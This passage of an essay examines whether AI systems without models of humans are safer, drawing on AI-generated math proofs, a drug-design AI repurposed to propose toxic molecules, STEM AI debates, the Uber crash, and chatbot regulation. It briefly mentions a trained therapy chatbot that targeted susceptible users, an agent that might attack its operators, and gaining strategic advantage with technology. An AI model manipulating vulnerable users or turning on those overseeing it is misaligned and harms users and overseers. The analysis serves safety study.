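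This protection covers only proofs in a form that a computer can read. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. In less than 24 hours, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned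 about the results that had no Lean proof.

This problem gets worse when a system makes thousands of attempts, because even careful screening can then let through many errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the 4,000 attempts were right, and that the company's screening kept all of these along with 2 per cent of the wrong ones. It would have kept 74 wrong results, about a fifth of all the results it kept. For proofs in ordinary language, the remaining check is an expert's judgement. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on an earlier set of research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

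People still have to check that a Lean proof addresses the intended problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim correctly states the famous problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept an easy proof that didn't settle the conjecture.

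A milder mismatch has already occurred. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

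Mathematicians took more care with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months of nonstop work, but two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools first confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement as the library's. Several separate programs then checked the proof.

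Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes another precaution. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, isolated from any malicious code in the original files. This bears on the second test because a Lean file is a program, so it could affect a mathematician's computer before she has read it.

The certification shows that people can rely on a result without understanding it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands Alpöge's proof. This is frustrating but fairly safe for a theorem. Somebody has to understand the design of a bridge or a reactor, however, because no equivalent of Lean covers everything people care about in those designs.

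Mathematics can also fail the third test. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model produced new results. Lattices are the basis of some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Axios does not suggest that the new results weaken this encryption, but a proof that weakened it could expose people's bank accounts and medical records, even if the proof contained no facts about those people.

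### Forty thousand poisons

Drug design is the hard case. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss arms-control conference had invited the company to talk about how people might misuse its technology. To prepare, the company changed its software, which normally penalised toxicity, to reward it instead. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, though nobody made any of them.

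The software had no model of human psychology, so it could not have flattered a reviewer or guessed what a chemist was thinking. It also could not hurt anyone unless somebody made what it described. A tool without a model of humans can therefore be harmless to run and still produce dangerous output.

The company deliberately reversed its software's objective, as OpenAI's researchers had done by accident with GPT-2 when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The software had almost no information about human preferences, but its knowledge of what is toxic to the human body was enough for it to aim for poisons. The designers had included that knowledge to protect patients, and without it the software could not have aimed for poisons or steered away from them.

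Having a person check the output gives no protection if that person wants the poison. In a paper with Filippa Lentzos of King's, the researchers therefore recommended controls on users. For example, developers could offer their models through an online interface, which gives developers more control over how people use the models. People could also use a hotline to report anyone who develops toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

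The researchers also admitted that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us", although they had spent decades using computers to improve health. It is therefore risky to rely on human examiners to foresee harms that a system without a model of humans cannot, because examiners may know a great deal about people and still not think to ask about misuse.

### How much can people put into the task?

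In 2019, Shah doubted that human-blind systems would produce results worth having if people gave them only tolerant tasks. He reasoned that because it takes many bits of information to pick out what people want, the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most of these bits and interpret them correctly. Keeping these bits out of a system limits how useful it can be. To illustrate, Shah compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which he assumed ran mostly on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

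He made the same complaint about other safety methods that seem to need no human model, including penalties for side effects and confining a system to an isolated computer. He wrote that supporters of these methods argue only that the methods make a system safe, but that a system also has to be useful, which will require modelling people. He thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but he expected them to reach a limit too.

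Suppose a transit design involves 100 yes-or-no choices that matter to people, and engineers can settle 60 of them in the specification. A system with no information about the other 40 has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of guessing them all correctly. Few real tasks require every choice to be right. People can live with a tram stop on the wrong side of the road, for example. But proving a theorem leaves almost no such choices, because nearly any valid proof will do.

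Shah's argument is weaker when the answer doesn't depend on what people want. For example, a system can predict how a protein folds without any information about people's wishes, and the prediction is valuable because the shape is hard to calculate. Shah's bits measure how much a system needs to know about what people want, not how much work it can save them.

Shah also applied the argument to independent audits. He reasoned that a system whose designs reliably match what people want must have some information about their preferences, and so at least a slight human model. This is a good objection to a system that fills in the 40 missing choices by itself. It matters less if engineers put the information into the specification or reject most of what the system proposes.

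### Garrabrant's three claims

Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that people need a boundary that keeps the bad behaviour out and leaves enough good behaviour inside to get the world through the dangerous period. He thought separating all good behaviour from all bad behaviour was very hard, and that people do not need to do it. He suggested letting a system think about things like better transistors, scanning technology and quantum computers, but not about humans, agency or the wider world.

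In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, Scott Garrabrant suggested that people may be able to build a very capable general system that only solves problems in a field such as physics, that such a system may be safer than one that models humans, and that it may be enough to save the world. He gave moderate odds that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible chance that they could be enough. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about all three claims.

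Shah accepted that narrow systems such as AlphaFold can work without models of humans. He would still have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without them, because learning from people how to reason seemed so much easier. Garrabrant thought that methods similar to self-play might work for mathematics, and perhaps for physics in a simulated world. Hobson added that such methods suit problems that a computer could solve by trying every possibility if it had unlimited time, which might include building a general solver for differential equations.

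On safety, Shah's main doubt was about systems far more capable than people, which would have reasons to study people for themselves.

Their ideas were least concrete on whether such a system would be enough. Garrabrant's example was to have the system develop brain-scanning technology and an enormous computer, and then to run a vast network of simulated people who consult one another. He thought this would be much safer than training an AI to approximate such a network. He called the plan silly and meant it only to show that better technology could, in principle, improve safety.

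Others at the discussion looked for a more realistic route. Ben Pace suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used advanced technology to gain a strategic advantage, perhaps by providing so much value to others that they let the inventor shape what happened next. Shah thought this would be hard for anyone who was not already a major power. Hobson could not see how to take control with such a weapon, even by causing massive destruction. Joe Collman pointed out that control would not be enough, because the problem of making AI safe would remain. Shah said he would bet against the third claim unless the scenario was pretty weird, though he hesitated to say he was 99 per cent confident.

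Garrabrant could think that the three claims were unlikely to all be true and still want people to work on them. Suppose the claims have probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, each assuming that the ones before it are true, so that the probability of all three being true is 0.03. If a plan that depends on all three would remove the whole risk from AI when it succeeds, it removes 3 per cent of the risk on average. Shah said he would rather back a plan that was likely to work and could halve the risk. If that plan has an 80 per cent chance of working, it removes 40 per cent on average. But Garrabrant did not think he had any plan that was likely to work. Someone who gave Shah's plan a 4 per cent chance would expect it to remove only 2 per cent, and would prefer the first plan.

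With these invented numbers, the choice depends on how well the alternative is likely to do, and the estimate for human-blind systems stays the same. Another reason Garrabrant wanted more work on these systems was that very few people were doing any.

Shah did accept one practical conclusion, that AI should be steered towards tasks such as science and manufacturing and away from marketing and recommendations. Companies could do this with their existing systems, without first working out how to keep knowledge of people out of them.

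### Competing with systems that have read everything

Hubinger judged each proposal partly on its competitiveness, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead, and whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. STEM AI's narrow subject matter is an obvious weakness on the second test. But *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* suggests that using STEM AI to solve problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and might give its builders enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning other systems.

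The third test makes STEM AI less attractive. Hubinger lists cures for major illnesses among its benefits, but a system that can find cures can probably also find poisons. The tasks that would make STEM AI most valuable often fail at least one test.

In 2020, Hubinger left open how well machine learning would do on hard scientific problems compared with language. Several of the most successful recent systems in mathematics are general-purpose models, which partly answers the question for that field.

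| System | Result | What kind of system it is |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein shapes | Narrow, trained on laboratory data |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Solved four of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Built for mathematics, with a language model joined to search |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | Solved five of six Olympiad problems | General-purpose language model |
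| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | New results on old open problems, according to OpenAI | General-purpose model |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 | 722 manuscripts | General model, as far as OpenAI has described it |
| An internal version of Claude, November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge | General-purpose model |

DeepMind's AlphaProof did not exclude information about humans either, though it is often treated as the narrow alternative. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad systems combined a language model pretrained on text with elements of classic search algorithms. A year later, OpenAI's model solved one more problem than they had, writing its proofs in ordinary language without any tools. An OpenAI researcher said it had received very little competition-specific training.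 According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the same reinforcement learning system also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest.

OpenAI's October manuscripts rely heavily on human mathematics. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* cites an analysis by the engineer Will DePue, who found that 37 of the manuscripts cited one mathematician, Osamu Fujino of Kyoto University, 120 times in total. A system trained only on generated puzzles could not have used his work. It might have found the same results another way, but only after rediscovering a good deal of modern geometry.

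All this exposure to human writing did not make the manuscripts easy to read. Infobae reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. This weakens one argument for human models, that a system with knowledge of its readers can explain itself to them. That knowledge doesn't help if neither the training nor the instructions reward using it.

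OpenAI says the results also took little computing to produce, on average about as much as ChatGPT Pro, its paid service, uses in three hours of thinking. Nearly all came from giving a single agent a single instruction, although some needed several attempts. The Navier–Stokes result took far more computing, with about 10,000 agents working for about 88 hours, or roughly 880,000 agent-hours.

These figures leave out the cost of training, where a general model has a large advantage. If a hypothetical company spends $1 billion on training a model and earns 5 per cent of its revenue from scientists, those scientists have to cover only $50 million of the training cost. A company that sells only a science system has to recover the whole cost from scientists, so with the same customers its training would have to be twenty times cheaper. A narrow system may well be that much cheaper to train for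 a task like protein folding, but this is less likely for scientific reasoning in general.

Scientists are also getting used to general models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI describes a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Meta says that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). A system designed without a model of humans would have to be much better at mathematics to persuade them to switch.

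This comparison isn't fair, because the large companies have put their money and computers into general models. There is little evidence of what a human-blind system could do with the same resources. In Go, a program that learned without human games surpassed the ones that had studied them. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that the same will happen in other fields, and success in mathematics or science would make Garrabrant's first claim much more plausible.

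Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) names Harmonic, Logical Intelligence, Axiom Math and Math Inc. as companies that specialise in mathematics. But Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that corporate interest comes partly from a belief that combining machine learning with mathematical precision is the key to general intelligence. A company with that aim has little reason to limit its system to mathematics.

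Competition also affects whether an AI system without human models could protect anyone. Shah argued in 2019 that research on such systems helps only if their builders can avoid making the most useful AI until they solve the problems with human models. That would take either very strong global coordination or one group with a sudden, large lead. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported advances in mathematics. If one of them gave up human models, the others could keep using them.

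A system without a model of humans might even help people build systems that have one. Chip layout passes all four tests almost completely, yet better chips make every kind of AI cheaper to train. Some mathematics could have a similar effect. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, and said that the disproof reopened questions about the speed of such tasks. If a discovery led to faster algorithms, people building systems that model humans could use them too.

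Hubinger worried that STEM AI could speed up AI development without helping to align it. He considered it the only one of his eleven proposals that could not help with alignment research at all. The four tests do not catch this problem because they cover one task at a time, and the harm comes from what other people do with the results.

Gurkenglas, a participant in the 2021 discussion, suggested that a system might need only decision theory to work on AI safety. Decision theory is the study of how agents should choose, and it does not obviously involve modelling humans. But Gurkenglas also warned that a system that understands agents in general might attack whoever is running it, without knowing that they are human.

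## Which tasks become dangerous without a model of humans?

A task can fail the four tests and still be fairly safe for a system without a model of humans. Transit design fails three of them, but a planning office can spend a year examining a design before construction begins. The danger is greater when a system deals with people directly and must act before anyone can review what it does.

How much an AI system needs to know about people depends on its task. A warehouse robot mostly needs to know where they are. A self-driving car also needs to predict how they will move, and a machine that helps carry a stretcher needs to predict how its partner will react to it. A chatbot that people confide in needs to recognise their state of mind. Each task requires a fuller model of humans than the one before, and a fuller model gives the system more information it could use to manipulate someone.

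### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline, in fractions of a second, of what the software registered.

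The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software's prediction of her path depended on how it labelled her. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
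| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for jaywalking. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only by measuring the speed of an object it consistently labelled a pedestrian.

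The software predicted the collision too late for the car to stop. It could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared, and could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so by a rough calculation the car needed about 42 metres to stop from about 20 metres per second. It still had enough room 2.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 48 metres away, but it was only about 20 metres away when the software finally predicted a collision. The software then held back from braking for a second, a delay that Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms, and gave the operator no alert during that second. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

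The software did contain a crude model of human behaviour, which assumed that people cross at crosswalks. It might have done better if it had instead assumed that anything moving towards the car's lane will probably keep moving. Volvo's built-in emergency braking system offers some support for this, since it brakes for people and vehicles ahead without any information about where they mean to go. Uber turned this system off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed of impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

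After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep a record of an object's past positions when the system reclassifies it. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Remembering where she had been requires only knowledge of her as a physical body.

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people tend to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. Designers who rely on a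 person as a machine's backup need a good model of that person, even if the machine has none.

### Crowds that make room

In a thin crowd, a robot can treat people as moving obstacles and wait for a gap, but this fails in a dense crowd. Once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planning program rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem.

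To find a way through a dense crowd, a robot has to predict how people will respond to it. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a crowd in a corridor, and the gaps between people are 50 centimetres wide. Even if it could predict exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there, it would find no way through. A person of the same width would get through because the people on either side would each move over a little. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, points out that a workable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause found that the robot's failure to find one has little to do with how well it predicts each person's movements or how uncertain it is about them.

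This requires only a crude model of humans. The robot needs to represent that people tend to make room, but not why, and even the behaviourist genie could have a model like that.

A robot that freezes in a shopping centre is mostly a nuisance, but if it freezes in front of an emergency exit, people could die. The reservoir controller could avoid harm by never releasing water, but a robot may still be in somebody's way when it stands still.

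Predicting that people will make room also creates a risk, because a robot rewarded only for speed would do best to drive straight at them. If it met 1,000 people a day and 99 per cent of them stepped aside, it would hit the other ten, probably including some who could not see it or move quickly. A body-level rule that stops the robot just before contact would protect them. The robot could then use its model of cooperation to choose a route and the rule to avoid injuring anyone along it.

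### Cooking with a stranger

A Go program can ignore the possibility that its opponent is tired, because the opponent's mistakes only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this fails when a program and a person work together. In one of the paper's toy games, the two compete. The program picks a move that should earn it 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In another game, they share the score. The program picks a move that earns 8 points if the person plays perfectly, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1.

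The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points. One agent trained only with copies of itself, and another trained in a small population of agents. A third trained with a simple imitation of human play, built from recorded games between people.

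Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five different kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation of human play scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant, but only after the researchers removed 41 games, including some in which people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way. With those games included, its lead over the agent trained with copies of itself was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

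In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data would usually only go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The researchers suspect that people adapted to these habits and that this made the performance gap between agents trained with and without human data smaller than in simulation. If so, the scores understate the problem, because they partly reflect how well people worked around a bad partner.

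Two years later, DeepMind researchers trained a better partner without any human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. They saved each agent when it was untrained, half-trained and expert, then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 saved versions. The saved versions no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

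The team recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. People delivered significantly more soups with the new agent than with any of the others, including one trained with an imitation of human play. They also preferred the new agent, although their preference for it over the imitation-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

Partners with different levels of skill turned out to be essential. The table gives average deliveries in longer simulated games.

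| Partner in the test | Agent trained with all 96 partners | Agent trained with the 32 experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

This result weakens the case for human data. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether their imitation of human play helped only by exposing the agent to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but the later experiment makes it more plausible. However, the comparison is not quite fair to human models, because Strouse and colleagues trained with an imitation based on half of just 25 recorded games, and a better one might have helped more.

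The result does not show that a system can work well with people without a model of them. The new agent had to adapt to its partner's habits and skill, and this ability carried over to people. If it adapts by predicting what its partner will do next, it has a human model under the definition used here, even though its training included no human moves.

The method also depends on a fixed score that matches what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes in a kitchen that also serves tomato soup. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues ignores this and spoils the orders by mixing onions with the tomatoes. The agent had learned to cope with clumsy partners but not with a partner who had preferences. Strouse and colleagues warn that their agent's behaviour is not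 guaranteed to fit its partner's preferences or welfare.

Later researchers have mostly tried to make training more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed clearly different conventions. When 25 people played with several agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent to beat people's average score with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also varied the kitchens, which Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 might help. Its agent outperformed earlier methods when paired with imitations of human players. Real people are still harder for agents to work with than other programs are. In a study with 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower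 than teams of two agents, which it attributes to differences in people's experience with the game.

Other researchers have built agents that explicitly model their partners. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) estimates its partner's type during play and adjusts its strategy. Modelling the partner does not always help. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a simpler agent did better than the partner-modelling agent in a kitchen where neither player can make and serve a soup alone.

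In these games, a bad partner means the team delivers fewer soups. If a robot were helping a nurse lift a patient, the same failure to adapt could injure someone. The nurse might pause because the patient winces, and a robot trained only with partners that never pause might keep lifting.

### Recognising distress

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I've found a home for the dog, so nobody needs to worry about me after Sunday." A system with no model of humans might treat this as a message about a pet, and a rule that looks for words such as "suicide" would miss the risk. The system has to infer that the writer may be planning suicide, which requires information about her state of mind.

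In *我们还是理性人吗？*, Fudan University's 辛, 沈 and colleagues (2026) report that several underage users of AI companions in the United States have killed themselves. They cite two lawsuits, Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI. These cases show that people bring such crises to chatbots, including chatbots not designed as crisis services. A lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot missed a warning, or that recognising the warning would have saved anyone.

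A worst-case rule does not work well for chatbots. A robot can slow down near everyone, but a chatbot that treated every user as suicidal would be useless to most people, and those in real danger might learn to ignore its warnings. Ending every sad conversation would be worse, because it would leave people alone when they had asked for company.

The chatbot therefore has to distinguish between users, and it will make mistakes. Suppose that in a million conversations, 1,000 people are in serious danger. The table compares two invented settings for a program that flags them.

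| Setting | People in danger flagged | People in danger missed | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict | 500 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

The sensitive setting suits a mild response, such as a kind reply with a helpline number, because a false alarm then does little harm. It would be a poor basis for calling someone's parents, since about eleven in twelve calls would be mistaken. The strict setting is better for those calls, but it misses half of the people in danger. A better model of humans would improve both settings.

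A better model would also put users at more risk. A system that can tell when someone is lonely or desperate can also tell when she is easiest to influence. If the company earns money from long conversations, it has an incentive to use this information to keep her talking. Training alone can also produce this kind of targeting, as it did with the simulated therapy chatbot that singled out susceptible users. Even if the system never misuses the information, somebody could steal the records or sell them.

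Developers could have a separate program detect distress and alert a trained person, without giving the chatbot any information about the user's mood. This only partly limits what the chatbot can exploit, because it needs some sign that a user is distressed in order to reply gently, and it can often get that sign from her words anyway.

### Laws that forbid modelling and laws that require it

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use software that infers boredom from workers' faces to decide whom to promote. The exception allows systems that protect people, so the law does not treat recognising emotions as always harmful.

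By contrast, China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require platforms to detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that if a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming content and encourage her to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to her life, such as an intention to kill herself, it must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. A provider would do well to require less evidence for the first response than for the second.

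The same rules are meant to limit how providers use their knowledge of users. They prohibit emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, as well as services designed to control users' psychology. Providers generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind her that the content comes from an AI. Obeying this rule requires the ability to recognise dependence, which would also help a less scrupulous provider encourage it.

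Monitoring was more open-ended in an earlier draft. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), providers would have had to analyse users' states of mind and assess their emotions and level of dependence, while protecting privacy. According to Latham & Watkins, the final duties focus on what providers must do once a user shows signs of trouble, but a provider can hardly notice those signs without monitoring conversations for them.

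The rules give special protection to minors and elderly people. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises them for using a single criterion to define vulnerable groups and proposes also considering users' mental condition. This would cover a depressed forty-year-old, but the provider would need to find out that she was depressed, which is much harder than checking a date of birth.

The rules also exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. This keeps many ordinary conversations free of monitoring, but a student may well tell a homework assistant about a crisis, and the rules would not require its provider to notice.

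US state laws are narrower. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft with laws in New York and California and finds that the American laws intervene only against extremes such as suicide and self-harm. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly describes state law as fragmented and centred on protecting children and preventing suicide, and argues that the United States should also treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages. To guard against suicide, a provider needs some way of recognising suicidal messages, but that takes a much smaller model of humans than judging whether somebody has become too attached to a chatbot.

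A system without a model of humans can fully comply with some duties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the EU's AI Act requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human from 2 August 2026. A fixed sentence at the start of each conversation could do this without any information about the user. The system could partly meet China's requirement to remind heavily dependent users after every two hours of continuous use, since a clock can measure the time but not the dependence.

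### What turns ignorance into danger

Working without a model of humans becomes more dangerous when stopping can also do harm, because the system then has to choose between risks. The danger grows further when the outcome depends on how a person responds, since a sensor can detect where someone is but not what they will do next. Speed alone does not create this danger. A factory robot moves too fast for anyone to review each action, but a light curtain can safely stop it when somebody comes near.

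| Task | What the system needs to know about people | Does stopping do harm? | Does the outcome depend on how people respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot behind a light curtain | Whether someone has come near | No | No |
| Driving in a city | Where people are and how they will move | Sometimes | In part |
| Moving through a dense crowd | That people make room | Sometimes | Yes |
| Lifting a patient with a nurse | What the nurse will do next and whether the patient is in pain | Yes | Yes |
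| Keeping a lonely person company | Whether the person is in distress | Yes | Yes |

The danger depends on the setting as well as the task. A driverless train on a fenced track needs far less information about people than a car does, because the fence keeps them out of its way. A robot that brings equipment to a nurse needs a much smaller model of humans than one that helps her lift patients. Designers can often make a system with a limited model of humans safer by narrowing its task.

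Lawmakers can do something similar. China's rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, according to Latham & Watkins. A provider that obeys the ban has to work out which users are minors, but it does not need a system that can judge whether a minor is becoming too attached to a machine.
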